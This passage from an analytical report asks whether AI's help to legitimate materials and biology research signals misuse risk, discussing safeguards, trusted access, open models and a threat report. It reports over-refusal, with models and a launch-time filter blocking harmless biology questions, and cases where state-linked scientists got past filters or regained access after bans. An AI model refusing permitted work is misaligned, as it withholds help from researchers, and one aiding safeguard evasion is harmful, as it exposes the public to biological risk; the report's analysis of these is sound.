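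The lower success rate matters much less than the change in what counts as "new". The laboratory made 36 compounds, some or all of them already known, which is a good demonstration of automation but not the revolution in materials science that discovering 41 materials in 17 days would have been.

However, automation may be more relevant than discovery for predicting misuse, because many malicious users would be satisfied with an existing substance if they could make it without expert help. The correction removes most of the evidence that AI was making discoveries, but leaves much of the evidence that a machine could replace routine human handling. That evidence is still limited, as it would be for any supervised facility, because experts built the A-Lab, chose its targets and kept it running.

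The episode also shows how long an overstated claim can go uncorrected. Detailed criticism appeared a little over three months after the original paper, but the official correction took almost 26 months. Observers risked overestimating AI's progress if they accepted the first announcement, or learning about 2023 technology in 2026 if they waited for the correction. Waiting a few months for independent experts to check the data would have been a reasonable compromise.

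Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab, an automated materials lab, now has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the scientists behind it, told the magazine, "I don't think people know what's about to hit them."

In their review, *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) are more reserved about what the early systems achieved. They say that self-driving laboratories have proved the basic idea, but that narrow scope, equipment that does not work well together and dependence on rules written by people have limited their impact. Each of these limitations makes it harder to transfer a success to another laboratory, whether its purpose is good or bad.

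### No measure of misuse in materials

There seems to be no prominent public study of misuse uplift in materials science, although a small one may exist. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds and the relevant chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cover only chemical and biological weapons. Without a measure of misuse uplift, nobody can check whether, or how much, it rises after beneficial progress. The early-warning argument is therefore untested in materials science, and the GNoME and A-Lab results cannot test it because they measure only beneficial progress.

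Reports of real misuse provide little evidence about chemistry and materials. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but has no area for chemistry or materials. The lack of such an area is only weak evidence that this misuse is rare, because the company selected notable examples rather than counting every case. Cases listed under conventional weapons could also involve materials science.

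Studies may be lacking partly because misuse is harder to define for materials. A biological or chemical weapon is a recognisable end product that treaties prohibit. Advanced materials are more often components, and the same heat-resistant material might go into a power station or a missile. Researchers would have to decide whether a slightly better missile counts as misuse, and whether that depends on which country builds it.

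The likely users also differ. A novice who could make an advanced material would usually still lack the rest of the weapon, so novice uplift is probably a smaller concern here than in biology. States and arms manufacturers have engineers, factories and a use for better components. They resemble legitimate materials laboratories much more closely than a lone attacker resembles a drug company, so AI might help them about as much as it helps those laboratories. This is a plausible reason to treat progress in materials as a warning about expert uplift, but it still lacks empirical support.

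Researchers could use a harmless task to start testing whether AI's benefit to experts carries over to weapons work. They could ask materials scientists to make a known compound to a demanding specification, for example, and randomly assign half of them to use AI. This would measure the benefit directly. Government specialists could then judge privately how many sensitive projects depend on the same steps, and say whether the benefit was likely to carry over, even if they never published their reasons.

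## Whether safeguards and controlled access break the link

A licensed laboratory can buy controlled chemicals that a malicious group would struggle to get. AI developers are trying to restrict access in a similar way, so that a model able to help both a vaccine team and a weapons team would in practice help only the vaccine team. If this works, faster vaccine research would be a much weaker sign of misuse uplift. But safeguards slow down legitimate scientists too, and they work best on systems that stay under the developer's control.

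### One model, two kinds of access

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small number of trusted partners, but with extra classifiers. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, a weaker Claude model answers it. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on most subjects, but only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 where the classifiers redirected requests.

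Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5. It knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but it considered the possible harm catastrophic, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and found about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. That figure counts all fallbacks, so it does not measure how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

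The change mostly helps students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds drug design to the list and advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology.

A professional biologist and a malicious user should therefore both get roughly Opus 5's level of help with restricted work if they use the public version. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 on long, realistic projects. Mythos 5's test scores would overstate how much help either user could get. The biologist's actual progress would be a better guide, because the same filter limits both users.

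### Letting vetted scientists through

Trusted access changes this by giving vetted users abilities that the public does not have. In late August 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to let life scientists use Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. Other researchers in biology and chemistry would stay on Opus-class models for now.

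OpenAI offers vetted organisations its mainline models for legitimate biological work, and directs those that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do.

Suppose a research task takes 100 hours without AI, 70 with an older model and 40 with a newer one. The table uses these invented figures to show how long the task would take under different safeguards on the newer model, assuming the safeguards work perfectly.

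| Safeguards | Vetted laboratory | Other laboratories | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| A filter for everyone | 70 hours | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| A filter, with trusted access | 40 hours | 70 hours | 70 hours |

If trusted access means that AI saves a vetted laboratory 60 hours but a malicious user only 30, the laboratory's progress overstates misuse uplift by a factor of two. Progress at laboratories without special access would still accurately indicate misuse uplift. Anyone using research progress as a warning of misuse would therefore need to know which model a laboratory had used and with what restrictions.

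Vetting probably works better against amateurs than against state programmes, whose scientists may have real qualifications and respectable employers. Some may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Trusted access could also make it easier to measure how much AI helps experts. Anthropic could admit approved laboratories in random order, then compare those that already have Mythos with those still waiting. The difference would show how much the restrictions hold back trained scientists, at least on harmless work, and give a rough idea of how much an expert weapons team might gain from the same access.

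### Removing the knowledge itself

A filter leaves a model's abilities intact, but removing training data, as Anthropic has done, is meant to weaken the model itself. If developers removed too much data, the model would also be less useful to vetted scientists, because trusted access cannot provide knowledge that the model never learned.

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess about what to leave out of their training data. The omitted data often stays public, so another developer can choose to include it.

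Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep access to risky data, but does not think people should post it where nobody can track who downloads it. The National Academies propose treating new datasets as an early warning of new AI abilities, but a dataset available only to approved laboratories would be a weaker warning of misuse than one anybody could use.

### When filters refuse ordinary biology

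Filters that refuse legitimate work can also make AI look less useful to science than it is. If a drug company had switched to Fable 5 in July 2026 and found it no better than Opus, this would have been weak evidence about Fable 5's abilities, because a weaker model would have answered most of the company's biology questions in its place. The company's slow progress would therefore not have been a good reason to worry less about misuse.

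According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluations of Fable 5 included answers that had come from Opus 4.8, and testers had to separate the two models' answers themselves. Other testers got refusals instead of answers. A low score on a restricted subject could therefore reflect the filter more than the model's ability.

Observers can make the opposite mistake when a company relaxes its filters. Biology students might have found Fable 5 much more helpful in September than in June, even if the model had not changed. An observer who saw only the students' progress might have credited it to a jump in AI's ability.

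The best recent measurements of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) come from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark that tested 52 language models on 542 questions written by 15 experts. *BioTIER* classes 398 of the questions as ones that models should refuse to answer for general users, and the other 144 as ones they should answer. Many of the 144 are harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as virology or biosafety, so they are a hard test of whether a filter can distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

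Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the smallest share, 76.3%, refusing about 34 of the 144 on average. It also refused the largest share of risky questions, 96.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 was similar, answering 78.7% of the harmless questions and refusing 95.5% of the risky ones. The harmless questions these two models refused were mostly close to the boundary with risky ones, so their filters seem too strict near that boundary rather than across biology in general.

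These percentages are hard to translate into lost research. An ordinary biologist would probably get fewer refusals than Sonnet 4.6's score suggests, because the benchmark deliberately includes many borderline questions, but a virologist might get far more. Of the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the public, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask about. A model that refused all 149 would get full marks for them, even if the person asking was working on a vaccine.

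Strict safeguards do not always make a model less useful. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5% in the first test, and its answers to the harmless ones hardly changed. Refusal rates on the risky questions fell by 12 and 15 percentage points for two other companies' models. Public access to risky information can evidently change a lot within weeks, so a forecast of misuse uplift based only on a model's abilities could soon be wrong.

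Companies also admit that safeguards can hinder legitimate research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial research. Anthropic says that false positives were rarer for biology than for some other restricted subjects as of September 2026, but doesn't give a rate.

Users frustrated by safeguards may switch to other AI models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If scientists do the same, a strict filter will reduce one company's contribution to beneficial progress more than it reduces beneficial progress overall.

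### Models and tools that anyone can download

All these measures work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it independently. Its developer can train it to refuse some requests, but cannot vet every user, watch for suspicious patterns or withdraw the copies people already have.

In BioTIER, every open-weight model ranked in the lower half for refusing risky questions, and the highest refusal rate among them was 47.1%. Marshall and colleagues scored only whether a model gave the kind of information requested, not whether the information was accurate or usable, so a model that refuses less may still provide less uplift.

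Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones, though steadily improving. If they keep catching up, restrictions on closed models will delay some misuse uplift rather than prevent it. Suppose vetted laboratories get a new closed model in January and an equally capable open model appears in October. The laboratories' progress would overstate misuse uplift in January, but it would give up to nine months' warning of what people might be able to do with the open model in October.

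This is one of the better cases for treating beneficial progress as a leading indicator, because vetted scientists would get the gain first, and for a known reason. Their results would still have to become visible before October, so the developer would probably have to collect early results from participants and share them with the government.

Trusted access has less effect on biological design tools because many are already open. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. The percentages match 13 of the 57 tools assessed in detail for the index that Chan and colleagues describe, and 8 of those 13. These numbers are small, and we can't infer from them what share of the 1,107 tools in the full index is open. But even one capable open tool could matter a great deal to an expert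 team that knew how to use it.

Developers have been slow to add safeguards to new tools. Bettelheim and Owens cite researchers from six universities, who warned in 2026 that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. A malicious expert could use the same open tools as legitimate laboratories, so the laboratories' progress with those tools is more relevant to expert misuse than their progress with a restricted chatbot. It is less relevant to misuse by novices, who may not know how to use the tools.

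### Five cases from one company

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The company said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries.

| Case | Research | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|
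| 1 | Gain-of-function research on a virus, planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the original grant requests, but Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| 2 | Gain-of-function research on another virus | Planning and data analysis over several weeks, using Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | How a family of viruses evades immune defences | A complete grant application in about an hour |
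| 4 | Toxins from venomous animals, as a source of painkillers and other medicines | A database and a system for designing new molecules |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Computational work and progress reports |

The users were mostly trained scientists with institutional or state support, and some reached Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It became suspicious because of the combination of sensitive research, institutional connections and attempts to hide who was using Claude or why. In the fifth case, for example, the researcher told Claude to keep parts of the progress reports vague.

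Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because more careful ones would make their work look beneficial. This is sensible, but it makes the evidence hard to interpret. If legitimate research and a well-disguised weapons project look the same, a harmless appearance is not evidence for or against a researcher. Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the first case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

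Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also told government authorities and other AI companies, but the operator regained access within days.

The filters blocked the original requests in the first case and restricted the second to weak models, where Anthropic thinks Claude provided limited and mostly clerical help. The last two projects went ahead largely unhindered. This was intended, because the filter on those models was designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophic harm, and these users were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines.

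Safeguards of this kind therefore weaken the link between beneficial progress and novice uplift much more than the link with expert uplift. Anthropic concluded that filters alone could not separate good and bad uses of advanced biology. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through trusted access, which involves checking users and their institutions and storing enough data to detect misuse.

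### How outsiders read the cases

Two former US officials who reviewed the report before its release found it alarming. Andrew Weber told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, and wanted only trusted researchers to have access to such capable tools. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the report as real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use advanced AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

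Weber's description is stronger than Anthropic's, since the company did not say that any of the scientists were developing weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying that the research concerned current public health threats, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A military connection does not prove an offensive purpose either, because the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

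Koblentz thinks that users who hide from Anthropic could be part of a secret programme, or could be scientists who simply want the best tools for their careers. To tell which, he would look at their earlier publications, their funding, their institutions and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity likewise told Gounder that the users in these cases could be legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

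Another critic, a social media user quoted in The National (2026), accused Anthropic of saying "more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic withheld the details that outsiders would need to check its claims. But the company had good reason, because it could not tell whether the scientists had done anything wrong, and naming them could have put them in danger.

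Koblentz's reading seems the most reasonable on the available evidence. The cases show that trained scientists with state connections want AI's help with sensitive biology and that some will break a company's rules to get it, but not that any of them wanted a weapon.

The cases also do not measure uplift. Nobody knows how long the third researcher would have needed to write the grant application without Claude, or whether the work done in that hour was good. A funded project would still need years of experiments. Because none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models, they provide little evidence about what Anthropic's most capable models could add.

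These cases offer some support for the idea of a shared bottleneck. If the researchers were legitimate, they were ordinary beneficiaries of AI, and if they were not, they still needed the same help with planning, analysis and writing. But the same case could count as either beneficial progress or attempted misuse. If the fourth researcher discovers a good painkiller, someone may well list it among AI's contributions to medicine.

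In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but, as Gounder points out, Anthropic did not say how many. Even in this group, any speedup from AI would mostly have been in ordinary research.

Five cases chosen by one company cannot show how common such efforts are or whether they are increasing. If Anthropic caught half of these efforts one year and four-fifths the next, its count would rise by 60% even if the true number stayed the same. Reports from several companies would be far more informative if they used the same definitions and stated how much activity each company had searched. But Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary,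 and Gounder notes that no US law required the company to publish its report.
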